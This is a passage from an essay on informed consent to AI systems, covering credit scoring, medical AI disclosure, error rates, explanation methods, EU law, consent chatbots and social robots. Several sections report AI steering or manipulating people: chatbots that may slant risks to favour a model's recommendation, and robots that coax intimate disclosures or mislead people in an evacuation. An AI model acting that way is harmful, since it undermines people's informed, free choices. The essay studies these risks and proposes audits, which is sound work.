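| A bar that rises with the stakes (Dougherty, 2020) | Valid, as she knows the main risks and the alternative | Probably valid for a small loan, as he chose not to read | Invalid, as the company's omission explains her choice |

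None of the standards clearly permits what happened to the user, although customary disclosure and independent protection don't clearly forbid it. Under the substantial-understanding standard, she lacked an important fact, and under the reasonable-person and particular-person standards, the company should have told her. Even the minimal standard leads to the same conclusion once Millum and Bromwich add their rule against withholding information. A company can therefore put "non-refundable" on the approval screen without first choosing a theory of consent.

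The standards lead to different conclusions in the patient's case because they differ on whose view of relevance counts. Her doctor followed the custom, and it's unclear whether most patients would care about the model, but she would have. Her consent is valid under the standards based on control or deal breakers, since knowing about the model wouldn't have changed her decision. She may still have a complaint against the doctor, as she might against a friend who kept something from her.

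The sharpest disagreement is over the applicant who didn't read what the bank truthfully told him in plain words. Dougherty holds that in such cases a person can take responsibility for his own ignorance, at least about some facts. The bank has done nothing wrong if ignorance undermines consent because other people exploit it. But if the reason is that people can't authorise what they don't understand, the bank may lack the applicant's authorisation through no fault of its own.

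The first view is more convincing for an ordinary loan, because otherwise anyone could make his own consent invalid by looking away while someone told him the facts. But the refugee's case suggests a limit, because some risks are so serious that a person's agreement means little unless he knows about them. If the applicant were putting up his house as security, the bank should make sure he understood that he could lose it.

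The bank also has a practical reason to do more than disclosure law may require. If 100,000 applicants each read the small print for ten minutes, they would spend more than 16,000 hours in total, while someone at the bank could take a minute to write "a score will decide this application" above the signature line.

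## What people need to know about an AI system

If a bank writes "a score will decide this application" above the signature line, the applicant knows that the bank uses a scoring system and how much the score counts. He doesn't know how often the score is wrong about people like him, or what he could do about a refusal. Those facts may be material to his choice, unlike most of what the programmers know about the system.

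### Facts that could change a choice

A patient learns very little from being told "we use AI", because the software could be sharpening images or deciding who has cancer. The software's role matters more than the fact that it is used. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery instead of monitoring. The doctor explains the risks of impotence and incontinence, but not that an AI system recommended surgery after analysing his age, tumour size and other records. He has lost little by not knowing this if she had already reached the same view herself. But if she was undecided and simply adopted the recommendation, the system's reliability matters to him about as much as hers.

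People may also need to know what the system predicts, because its name can mislead. Cohen describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on their care, and the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed. An ordinary doctor could not have discovered this and told her patients about it. Cohen therefore thinks regulators are better placed than the law of consent to deal with such bias.

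People may also need to know the system's error rates, who checks its output and what the alternatives are. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read a chest X-ray with no trained reader present. They say that patients don't learn that software read the X-ray or how often the software is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a person to check the result. Someone with tuberculosis whom the software clears by mistake may go home untreated and infect others. Brown and Yamoah infer much of this from how the screening programmes work, and acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand.

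Brown and Yamoah distinguish two problems that people often confuse. The software's reasoning may be impossible to follow, which is hard to fix. The clinic may also fail to tell patients that the software exists, which it could fix by telling them in one sentence of Swahili. To judge the software's error rate, patients would also need to know the alternative, because a mediocre reading from the software today may be better than a radiologist's reading in six weeks, and much better than no reading at all.

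### What a positive result means

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for a cancer that 1 percent of them have. Its model flags 90 percent of the people who have the cancer (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95 percent of those who don't (its *specificity*). The model therefore flags 90 of the 100 people with the cancer and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 people without it, or 495. Of the 585 people flagged, 90 have the cancer, or about 15 percent.

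The same calculation for one person uses Bayes' rule:

P(ill | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

A woman who hears only that the model "catches 90 percent of cancers" could easily conclude that she is 90 percent likely to have one. The model's overall accuracy wouldn't help her either. It classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, or 95 percent, but a program that labeled everyone healthy would be correct for 99 percent.

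The table compares this case with two others. In one, the hospital uses the same model on patients who already have symptoms. In the other, it screens a group for whom the model works less well, perhaps because its training data included few people like them.

| People examined (10,000 in each case) | Flagged | Flagged and ill | Chance of illness if flagged | Chance of illness if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
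| Screening: 1% are ill, sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | 585 | 90 | 15% | 0.1% |
| Patients with symptoms: 20% are ill, same model | 2,200 | 1,800 | 82% | 2.6% |
| Screening a poorly served group: 1% are ill, sensitivity 70%, specificity 90% | 1,060 | 70 | 7% | 0.3% |

If the woman with the shadow on her scan came for routine screening, she can use the 15 percent figure to decide about the biopsy, weighing it against the pain of the needle and against waiting for another scan. An account of the model's internals would not give her that figure, even if she understood every word. The model's internals are the same in the first two rows, but a flag means a 15 percent chance of cancer in one and an 82 percent chance in the other.

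A patient's doctor should use error rates for people like her if anyone has measured them, but "like her" is hard to define because it could take into account her age, her type of tissue and the machine that scanned her. The more narrowly the hospital defines her group, the fewer cases it has for measuring error rates. If only 20 people in the group had the cancer and the model flagged 14 of them, the measured sensitivity is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. She may be better off with a reliable figure for a broad group and a warning that it might not fit her.

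Researchers often report accuracy in ways that patients can't use. Brown and Yamoah cite an early Tanzanian test of the tuberculosis software, which found an "area under the curve" of 0.84. This means the software has an 84 percent chance of giving a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A health ministry can use this figure to compare products, but what a positive result means for one patient also depends on the cut-off score the clinic chose and how common tuberculosis is among the people it screens.

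### Whether opacity defeats consent

Critics of opaque models may think that knowing a model's error rate, however low, isn't enough for informed consent. They argue that a patient can't give informed consent to a treatment unless she can understand why her doctor recommends it, and that nobody can understand why if the recommendation rests on an opaque model.

Patients consent to anaesthesia without understanding its chemistry, and Cohen similarly notes that doctors recommend aspirin without explaining how it works. He contrasts them with a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. A patient would certainly want to know about the toy. Using it is outrageous because the doctor has no reason to think it works, not because she can't explain its answers. With a drug, she can rely on a regulator's review even if she has never read the trials. Cohen considers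 requiring doctors to disclose their reliance on a model only if it lacks comparable evidence. He then asks why the law wouldn't require the evidence directly, instead of using consent to get it.

The opacity argument also conflates two questions. The woman may ask why anyone thinks the shadow is a tumour, and her doctor may have to answer that a well-tested model flagged it. She may also ask why a biopsy would be better for her than another scan in three months. The answer depends on her chance of having cancer, how fast such tumours grow and how much she minds needles. Her doctor can discuss all of these without knowing how the model reached its result.

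Another reply is that human experts are opaque too. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the *equal opacity argument* and attributes versions of it to Zerilli and colleagues and to Buckner. It relies on experiments such as one by Johansson and colleagues, who showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. If doctors often make up their explanations in the same way, patients already consent to treatment without knowing what produced the advice, and it would be unfair to demand more from a model.

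Peters answers that giving a reason also affects what a person does next. A loan officer who says she refused an applicant because of his irregular income has committed herself to treating irregular income as a reason. If she later approves a similar applicant, colleagues may call her inconsistent, so she has an incentive to make her decisions fit what she said. Similarly, people in the photograph experiment tended to choose the face they had defended when they later saw the same pair. Strandberg and colleagues also tricked people into defending a political opinion opposite to the one they had given. Many still held the new opinion a week later, especially those who had given reasons for it.

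A program that explains an opaque model has no such influence on the model. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. A second program attributes the predictions to age, but the system actually relies on ethnicity. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation predicts many of the system's outputs correctly. The explanation will remain false until a programmer notices, since it doesn't make the system use age.

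This is a good answer to the claim that people are never more transparent than machines, which is the only claim Peters sets out to refute. He knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Because others rarely accuse people of inconsistency, he infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. That inference is weak for loan officers, because applicants never see one another's files.

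It helps less with consent, because the commitment affects only what happens after the reason is given. A man the bank has just refused wants to know what caused the refusal, and Peters accepts that giving a reason can't change what caused a past decision. The commitment is more useful to a patient who hears the reason before she decides. Suppose her doctor recommends a biopsy because the shadow has grown since last year, and a new measurement shows that it hasn't. The doctor is now under pressure to reconsider. If a program had instead guessed that growth was the reason for a model's recommendation, correcting the measurement might not change the recommendation.

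When a language model writes out reasons before its answer, those reasons become part of the text from which it produces the rest, so they can influence the answer. But they don't necessarily influence what it tells the next patient. Peters warns that humanlike explanations may mislead people, who reasonably expect someone who gives a reason to stick to it. A hospital that shows patients such an explanation should tell them if a second program produced it by guessing how the first one reached its decision.

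### Three explanations of a refused loan

People who ask for an explanation of an AI system may want to know how the system works, why it produced this output, or what would have changed the output. A very simple credit score shows the difference. Suppose that the bank lends to anyone who scores 500 or more, and calculates the score like this:

score = 400 + 5 × (annual income in thousands of pounds) − 40 × (missed payments)

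The applicant earns £28,000 and his record shows two missed payments, so he scores 400 + 140 − 80 = 460.

- **The mechanism** is the formula and the threshold of 500.
- **The reason for this output** is that two missed payments cost him 80 points and left him 40 short.
- **What would have changed it** is one missed payment instead of two, or an income of £36,000.

The second explanation helps him most if the record is wrong, because he can reply that he has never missed a payment. The third, which computer scientists call a *counterfactual* explanation, helps him plan. With a formula this short, he could work out both from the mechanism, but nobody can do that by reading through a model with millions of parameters.

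Developers often explain such models by approximating them. LIME, a program that Peters describes, makes small changes to the input and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for cases similar to the one being explained, and lists the factors with the largest weights. For a model that predicts whether someone has flu or food poisoning, the list might read "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". These factors come from the weighted sum, which may differ from the model itself. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who observes that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the model would be unnecessary.

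A bank can check a counterfactual explanation more directly, by changing the applicant's income to £36,000 and seeing whether the real model approves the loan. But the bank still chooses which changes to report. It might mention his income but leave out that a different postcode would also have got him the loan, a fact that might suggest discrimination. The explanation also holds only for the version of the model the bank tested. If he spends two years getting a better-paid job, the bank may have replaced the model by the time he applies again.

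A patient can't change her scan to get a better result, but an explanation of the output could still help her. If the model responded to a patch where she has an old surgical scar, she may have information that the model lacked. Changing the inputs can also show how sensitive a prediction is to them. Cohen describes an online calculator that estimates a very premature baby's chance of survival from its sex, whether it is a twin or triplet, and whether the mother received steroids. He imagines doctors and patients working together to adjust an AI system's uncertain inputs and see whether its recommendation changes.

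Cohen has doubts about this idea too. Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it slightly. Patients might therefore trust a model because they had played with it, whether or not it deserved their trust. The sessions would also take time that many doctors don't have.

### What patients care about

Surveys and experiments could show which of these facts patients consider material. The closest evidence Cohen found in 2020 was a survey that the consultancy PwC published in 2017. YouGov had asked more than 11,000 people in several countries whether they would let a robot operate on them instead of a doctor if studies showed that the robot did it better. For minor surgery, willingness ranged from 36 percent in the UK to 73 percent in Nigeria. For major surgery, 27 percent of British respondents were willing and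 58 percent were not, whereas 69 percent of Nigerians were willing.

These answers suggest that many people would want to know if a robot was going to operate on them, since many would refuse one even if it was better than a surgeon. They are weaker evidence that people would want to know about a model that only advises a doctor. The survey also didn't cover what people would want a doctor to tell them, and someone might gladly accept a robot but still be annoyed to learn about it afterwards.

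Cohen suggests a better experiment, in which two groups read the same treatment recommendation, but only one group's version mentions AI, and researchers compare what share of each group accepts. If 80 percent accepted without the mention and 65 percent with it, the mention would have changed the decisions of at least 15 percent. Equal acceptance rates wouldn't show that nobody cared, because AI might attract as many people as it put off. Cohen guesses that patients would care most when the decision is important and the doctor simply follows the system.

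Even good experiments would leave some problems unsolved. Whether patients care about AI depends partly on how common they think it is, which depends on whether doctors tell them about it. An answer from 2017 may therefore be a poor guide to what patients care about now. A court also has to decide what a *reasonable* patient would care about, which a survey can't settle. Cohen imagines a man whose brother died in a factory accident involving AI and who refuses to let an AI influence his cancer treatment. Knowing that his doctor used AI would plainly change his decision, but a court could doubt that a reasonable person would react the same way.

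### What doctors have to disclose

American states split roughly evenly between the customary and reasonable-person standards of disclosure. Cohen concludes that under either, doctors are generally not liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped them reach a recommendation. He reaches this conclusion by comparing AI with things courts already know how to handle, and the answer depends on which comparison fits.

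If the model is one more influence on the doctor's thinking, it resembles a journal article or a lecture, which she isn't expected to list for patients. If she adopts its recommendations automatically, it looks more like a substitute doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey case, a patient's right to informed consent was violated when a different doctor performed the surgery than the one he had agreed to. Cohen considers this the best comparison for a patient who wants to sue. But such cases usually concern who performs an operation, and in some states the doctrine covers little beyond that.

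Cohen also considers *Moore*, a 1990 California case in which a doctor hadn't told his patient that he had a research and financial interest in the patient's cells. A hospital that adopted a model to cut costs might owe patients a similar warning, especially if the model made some patients' care slightly worse. In other cases, courts have required doctors to disclose their inexperience, which could apply to a general practitioner who can make a specialist diagnosis only with a model's help. Cohen finds all these arguments uncertain, though he thinks a claim would be more plausible if the model were unusually opaque or had an outsized role. A doctor who falsely denied using AI when the patient asked would be in a worse legal position, but few patients know to ask.

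Some state legislatures have since made their own rules. Since 1 September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since 1 January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that clinics produce with generative AI. Clinics must disclose in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A practitioner in Texas would therefore have to tell the woman with the shadow on her scan about the model, but California's law would not cover the model's reading of her scan.

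English law probably does not require doctors to mention every use of AI. The *Montgomery* test requires them to disclose material risks and reasonable alternatives, so a model that adds no risk gives them nothing to disclose. A patient's dislike of AI is not a risk of the treatment. But if the model misses more cancers than an unaided radiologist would, the doctor should probably tell the patient about that risk and the option of an unaided reading. The same reasoning could eventually apply to doctors who don't use AI. If a model finds more cancers, a patient may have reason to know that her hospital doesn't have it.

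The law of battery, which protects people from unauthorised touching, matters more for surgical robots than for models that read scans, because the models don't touch the patient. A patient in Britain's National Health Service has no right to a particular surgeon, but she may assume that a qualified practitioner will operate, so her consent might not cover a robot that operates by itself.

### Whether to disclose by routine

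Cohen argues that telling every patient about every use of AI would make the problem of overlong disclosures worse, because the list of things patients don't care about is enormous. A hospital could satisfy a disclosure rule with a vague sentence about "machine learning" that helps nobody. Singling out AI may also lead patients to reject good advice and be harmed as a result. He compares this with special consent rules for abortion, which legislators have often used to discourage women from having one.

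A hospital might instead ask each patient whether she wants to know how her doctor reached the recommendation. Cohen doubts that people can answer without knowing what they would hear. He compares the question to being told, "I heard a large number of people talking about you yesterday", and asked whether you want the details. But doctors already let patients refuse information about risks, and a patient who agrees to hear about AI can stop the explanation if she loses interest.

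The case for routine disclosure is stronger when nobody reviews the AI system's output. Brown and Yamoah want patients to know when an autonomous system is diagnosing them, partly so that they can ask for a human check. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance goes further and recommends including the use of machine learning in the consent process for diagnosis and treatment generally.

Much of Cohen's objection concerns long or vague disclosures. A doctor could instead say, "A computer model flagged this shadow. Of every hundred people it flags in screening, about fifteen turn out to have cancer. I've looked at the scan myself and I agree that we should check." That takes less than half a minute and covers the model's role, its reliability and who reviewed the scan. This seems worth saying whenever the model substantially affected the recommendation, but not when it only sharpened the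 image.

### European rights to notice and explanation

In the European Union, a loan applicant has stronger rights than most patients do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. These exceptions cover decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards.

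Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions under Article 22 a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling extended both articles to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her, in a form she could understand.

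The court said that sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) might be enough. If the credit agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The applicant with 460 points could therefore learn that an income of £36,000 would have been enough, though he might never see the formula.

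Article 26(11) of the AI Act, reproduced by activeMind.legal, also requires an organisation to tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. These systems are listed in Annex III and include most credit scoring. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027, along with the duties on human oversight.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system has contributed to a decision that significantly affects them and that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* requires the organisation to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right can apply even if a loan officer makes a genuine decision using the system's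 score. Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply in that case. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

The date from which people can use this right is less clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the main rules in Chapter III, but the European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX, which suggests that it already applies. However, Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying those systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that until then none of its systems legally counts as high-risk.

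The European Union also amended Article 111, so older systems may be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is already in use before the Chapter III rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt a bank that kept an old scoring system unchanged from both the duty to notify and the duty to explain. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

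The woman with the shadow on her scan gains little from either article. Both apply only to systems covered by Annex III, and a diagnostic model normally counts as high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device. If her doctor genuinely reviews the scan, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply either. What she hears about the model then depends mainly on her country's medical law and on her doctor.

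The right to an explanation also comes too late to inform the applicant's consent, because it arises only after the bank has decided. It can still help him dispute the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, the applicant would need to see the personal data the bank used as well as a counterfactual. If the bank told him only that he needed to earn £8,000 more, he might never find out that it had recorded two missed payments that belonged to somebody else.

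## Relying on trust, and being able to refuse

Some AI systems can change the way they work, so a person who accepts the terms of service can't know what she will be agreeing to later. A better consent form wouldn't help her, because the company doesn't know either. Etye Steinberg, in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, calls this problem *radical ignorance*. For example, a bank can tell an applicant how its present model would score her, but nobody can tell her how a model that keeps learning will score her next year.

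Steinberg argues that a person's consent to such systems can be valid without being perfectly informed when institutions protect her autonomy. People face the same ignorance in other settings and still seem able to consent, which Steinberg attributes to the institutions around them.

Biobanks are a similar case, because donors agree now to studies that nobody has designed yet. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (2025) warns that such broad consent is efficient but can undermine donors' autonomy, because they learn too little about future uses. Someone taking an institutional approach would ask what other protections donors have, such as a committee that reviews each new study.

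It is harder to say in general which conditions are enough. Singh offers a practical test based mostly on a person's surroundings. Consent is valid if the rules of the system the person is acting in don't prohibit it, and if the party receiving it has neither subjugated nor misled them. Singh also describes a subjective test, which requires the person's beliefs to be true and include the relevant facts. Someone who is radically ignorant would find it very hard to pass the subjective test, but could still pass the practical one.

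Institutions can make up for missing knowledge by limiting what can happen. The user who let her agent make all future payments may have no idea how next year's version will choose, but her bank could cap its spending at £300 a month, and a regulator could make the company pay for outside tests of each new version. She still couldn't predict what the agent would buy, but she would know the most it could spend each month. A cap works for financial losses, but nobody can set one on the harm from a cloned voice once copies are circulating.

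One objection is that protecting autonomy doesn't secure consent. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that ignorance and false beliefs leave a person's autonomy intact but can undermine her consent. If he is right, the user's consent might be invalid even if her institutions protected her autonomy perfectly. The spending cap meets this objection because it changes what she is consenting to. She permits travel payments of up to £300 a month, and she understands that. Other protections, such as a right to compensation, are valuable but don't secure her consent, because they leave the permission as vague as before.

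### Well-placed trust

The user has to trust the people who set the cap and run the tests. Her trust is well placed if they deserve it for that task. O'Neill's proposal of a short leaflet backed by a fuller one suggests how a patient might find out. If she reads only the short leaflet, she is trusting the hospital about the rest. But she can ask for the fuller one, pick a claim she can check, and see whether it is true. A thirty-page form gives her more to read without making it easier to tell whether the hospital is honest.

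A related view is that people can justifiably rely on a process they can't follow if it is reliable enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides. One opponent of mandatory explanations argues that patients don't need to know how a treatment works, as with anaesthesia and aspirin. A supporter answers that a doctor who can explain an upsetting diagnosis treats the patient with more dignity and may keep her from denying it. These are good reasons to want an explanation, but they concern the quality of care and don't show that consent without an explanation is invalid.

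Patients can also trust a model more or less than its reliability justifies. A hospital might have an excellent model but give patients no reason to believe in it, or have a poor one that they trust completely. A published error rate helps patients match their trust to the model's reliability, especially if whoever measured it had nothing to gain from a good result.

*Online consent* argues that uninformed agreement to a website's terms is prima facie valid if the person has first legitimately exercised a right not to know what they contain. This covers someone who decides that the terms aren't worth reading, but not someone who clicks from habit without deciding anything, and the company can't tell the two apart. Skipping the terms is also sensible only if something keeps them tolerable, such as a consumer law that bans the worst ones.

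Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that many medical decisions lie below a "waterline", where they are justified by a balance of fairness and patients' welfare rather than by respect for each patient's autonomy. A hospital's choice of diagnostic model may well be one of these decisions. If so, a hospital that buys a bad model can't excuse itself by pointing to a signed consent form.

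### Scaffolded autonomy

People buying a house consult websites, friends and a lawyer, and we still consider the decision their own. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) contrast this with medical consent, which often rests on one conversation with a doctor. They defend *scaffolded autonomy*, a model that Wilkinson and Levy developed earlier. In this model, other people and tools are part of what makes a person's decision autonomous, because they help her understand her options and apply her values to them.

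Allen and colleagues want language models to provide some of this support. A patient would first discuss her goals with her doctor, then use a clinically validated chatbot at home, for as long as she liked, to ask questions and think through her priorities. The chatbot would write a report of her concerns and of anything she seemed not to understand. The doctor would read the report, talk to her about the gaps, and confirm her consent.

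Patients often hold back questions because they don't want to waste a doctor's time, and a chatbot could make asking easier. It could also help patients make vague values more precise. A woman may care about both living longer and living well without ever having considered how many months of life she would give up to live better. But the chatbot could settle this for her through the order of its questions. Allen and colleagues suggest that it present several ways of weighing the two and leave her room to form a new preference.

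Allen and colleagues also have to explain how patients could trust the chatbot without trusting it blindly. They argue that people check familiar sources in the background, much as they notice when a memory seems fuzzy, and that an experienced user would similarly develop a sense of when an output needs checking. This seems optimistic, because a chatbot can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so its errors may not come with any such warning sign. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at telling false statements from true ones. Regular checks by clinical experts, which Allen and colleagues also want, look more dependable than a patient's sense that an output is wrong.

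### How people judged Consent-GPT

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) tested what the British public thinks of such a chatbot. Researchers recruited 416 people and analysed the answers of the 376 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read the same conversation with Robin, a patient who needs gallbladder removal, about the operation's risks, benefits and alternatives. One group read that Robin had talked to the surgeon, another to a junior doctor, and a third to an app called Consent-GPT. In every version, the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating.

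Participants rated whether Robin's consent was valid and whether they would have been satisfied in Robin's place. They then imagined that a known complication had occurred and rated from 0 to 100 whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital.

| Who talked to Robin | Participants | Agreed that the consent was valid | Would have been satisfied | Median support for suing if Robin had been warned | Median support if not warned |
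|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating surgeon | 124 | 98% | 97% | 10 | 75 |
| Junior doctor | 131 | 96% | 93% | 10 | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 121 | 88% | 60% | 20 | 81 |

Most people accepted consent obtained through the app, but far fewer would have been happy with it, and about 36 percent said they would have been dissatisfied. Someone can therefore think that consent is good enough to permit an operation and still want it obtained differently. Leaving out the warning raised median support for suing by more than 60 points in every group, whereas changing who gave the warning shifted median support by 10 points at most.

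GPT-4 wrote the conversation for all three groups. One participant wrote approvingly that "the actual surgeon explained everything", so part of the surgeon's advantage came from the label. But the study can't separate dislike of AI from a preference for meeting someone in person, because the surgeon and the junior doctor each talked to Robin face to face for ten minutes on the morning of the operation, while the app was available online for two weeks. A fourth group, in which a doctor answered questions online, would have helped.

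The participants were aged 19 to 60, with a median age of 32, so their answers don't show what older surgical patients think. The conversation was presumably free of serious mistakes, and people might be less forgiving of an app that had made one. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* also assumes that a human clinician remains responsible for judging whether the patient is competent and choosing freely, since on many accounts an AI can't bear that responsibility.

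### When one AI explains another's advice

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model flags the shadow on the woman's scan, and its chatbot then explains why she should have a biopsy. A critic could call this circular, because she is relying on an AI to understand what an AI has proposed.

The objection doesn't apply to much of what the chatbot tells her. The chatbot can take facts about biopsies, such as the width of the needle and the risk of infection, from medical guidelines that are independent of the diagnostic model. The objection is stronger when she asks how likely the shadow is to be a tumour. If the chatbot has only the model's output to go on, its explanation will repeat any mistake in that output, perhaps in more convincing words.

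The chatbot's report on the patient may also be unreliable. If the chatbot explains something incorrectly and the patient repeats the mistake, it may record that she has understood. The doctor could guard against this by asking her one or two questions before reading the report.

Independence also depends on financial interests. A chatbot from a different company would be a poor check if that company also earned a fee for each biopsy. Allen and colleagues call for hospitals to disclose commercial relationships, for independent auditors to look for biased recommendations, and for developers' financial interests to be kept separate from the institutions that provide care.

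It is difficult to tell whether a chatbot is steering patients, even if we compare the choices of patients who used it with those of patients who didn't. Allen and colleagues point out that a difference could be a good sign, since patients who understand more should choose differently. They expect a successful chatbot to lead more patients to choose complex treatments that require detailed understanding, but a chatbot that promoted expensive treatments would probably have the same effect.

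Their suggestion to compare patients' final choices with their stated values is better, provided the doctor writes those values down at the first meeting. If the chatbot is the only source for what a patient values, it could influence both the stated values and the final choice.

Auditors could also run a test that would be impossible with real patients. They could describe 200 imaginary patients to the chatbot twice each, once saying that the diagnostic model recommends a biopsy and once that it recommends waiting. The risks of a biopsy are the same in both versions, so if the chatbot makes them sound milder when the model recommends one, it is slanting the information to support the recommendation. Doctors have biases too. Allen and colleagues cite studies showing that even small gifts from industry can affect what doctors prescribe. But nobody could put a doctor through 400 such conversations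 to check for bias.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

Even well-placed trust can turn out to be mistaken, so people need to be able to refuse. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* connects consent to the republican idea in political philosophy that a person is free only if nobody can interfere with her at will, so someone with a kind master is still unfree. The paper would give patients information about a model's role in their care instead of an explanation of its inner workings, but only if their decisions remain voluntary. A hospital that didn't let patients refuse would fail that condition, even if it were trustworthy.

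Brown and Yamoah regard the rights to know about a diagnostic agent, to refuse it and to ask for human review as extensions of ordinary consent. Those rights are of little use without staff to honour them. In a clinic with no radiologist, for example, a patient who refuses the software gets no diagnosis.

Tufts University's *Consent and Consent Theater* says that consent is probably invalid when a person has no reasonable option or when an organisation bundles several requests together. The first condition is too strong, since it would rule out consent by a rich woman who must take an unpleasant drug or die. But a bank that closes the branch where loan officers used to judge applications has narrowed the options itself, so it can't say that applicants freely chose its scoring system.

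Tufts University also criticises organisations that send people a notice and assume consent unless they object, a practice it calls consent by forfeiture. O'Neill's objection to tacit consent applies here too. An opt-out can still be useful, but the organisation needs some other justification for what it does to people who stay silent.

Consenting to AI can undermine a person's future choices and make it harder to refuse later, which Pistilli and Trevelin call the autonomy trap. They propose permissions that change with the system's abilities, so that a user decides again when it can do something new. To keep users from approving out of habit, a company could ask only when an update would let the agent do something outside the original permission, such as reading medical records when it was approved only to book flights.

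Being able to reverse a decision helps only if the person discovers the problem in time. A fourteen-day right to cancel won't protect a traveller who learns on arrival, three months later, that her agent booked the wrong town. A right to cancel until shortly before the trip would suit her better, though the hotel would probably charge more for it.

The loan applicant needs something different, because he doesn't want to withdraw his application. He wants the bank to correct its decision or tell him how to get a better one. Researchers call the second option *algorithmic recourse*. It requires more than naming a number he has to reach, because changing one fact can change others. In the earlier example, an income of £36,000 would give him exactly the 500 points he needs. But if he takes on night shifts to earn the extra money and becomes so tired that he misses another payment, he loses 40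 points and is back at 460. Ji (2026) reports in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue people should be able to reverse such decisions dependably across a range of circumstances, not just in one.

### When knowing doesn't help

Most standards of consent assume that people who know about an influence can resist it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* questions this assumption for social robots, which communicate through faces, voices and gestures. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30 percent longer by using a script that drew on their cultural background. Another got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. In other experiments, robots led people to pour orange juice over a plant and to take a wrong turn during an evacuation exercise.

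Even infants respond to lifelike movement as a sign of another social being, and adults become attached to film characters they know aren't real. So a user may know that a robot is only tracking her face and still feel that it is listening to her. *Knowledge Isn't Power* concludes that some users may be unable to make a meaningful decision no matter how well informed they are.

The experiments show that robots can influence people. To show that knowing about a robot's technique doesn't protect people from it, researchers would have to compare people who had been warned with people who hadn't. The comparison with films also has limits, because viewers don't usually give money to a character who makes them cry. People can become strongly attached to a machine. When the chatbot Replika stopped holding erotic conversations in 2023, its users were so distressed that the company posted information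 about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for existing users. They were always free to stop using Replika, but stopping would have been painful for some.

If warnings do fail, designers and lawmakers can still make refusal easier. *Knowledge Isn't Power* mentions that a robot might be able to hand someone an object but not take it back, which forces the person to keep it. Lawmakers could require shops to use robots that accept returns. They could also say that no sale by a robot is final until the next day, so that customers can change their minds at home, away from the robot, and don't need to resist its charm in the shop.

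### The illusion of opting

A person can have the right to refuse and never think to use it. Ji addresses this problem with a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person *opts* when she faces a decision that will change her life and is hard to reverse, and is aware of the life she is giving up. A person who *converts* is pushed into a new outlook without a genuine choice, and a person who *drifts* becomes committed through many small steps without noticing. Ji argues that AI can make conversion and drift look like opting.

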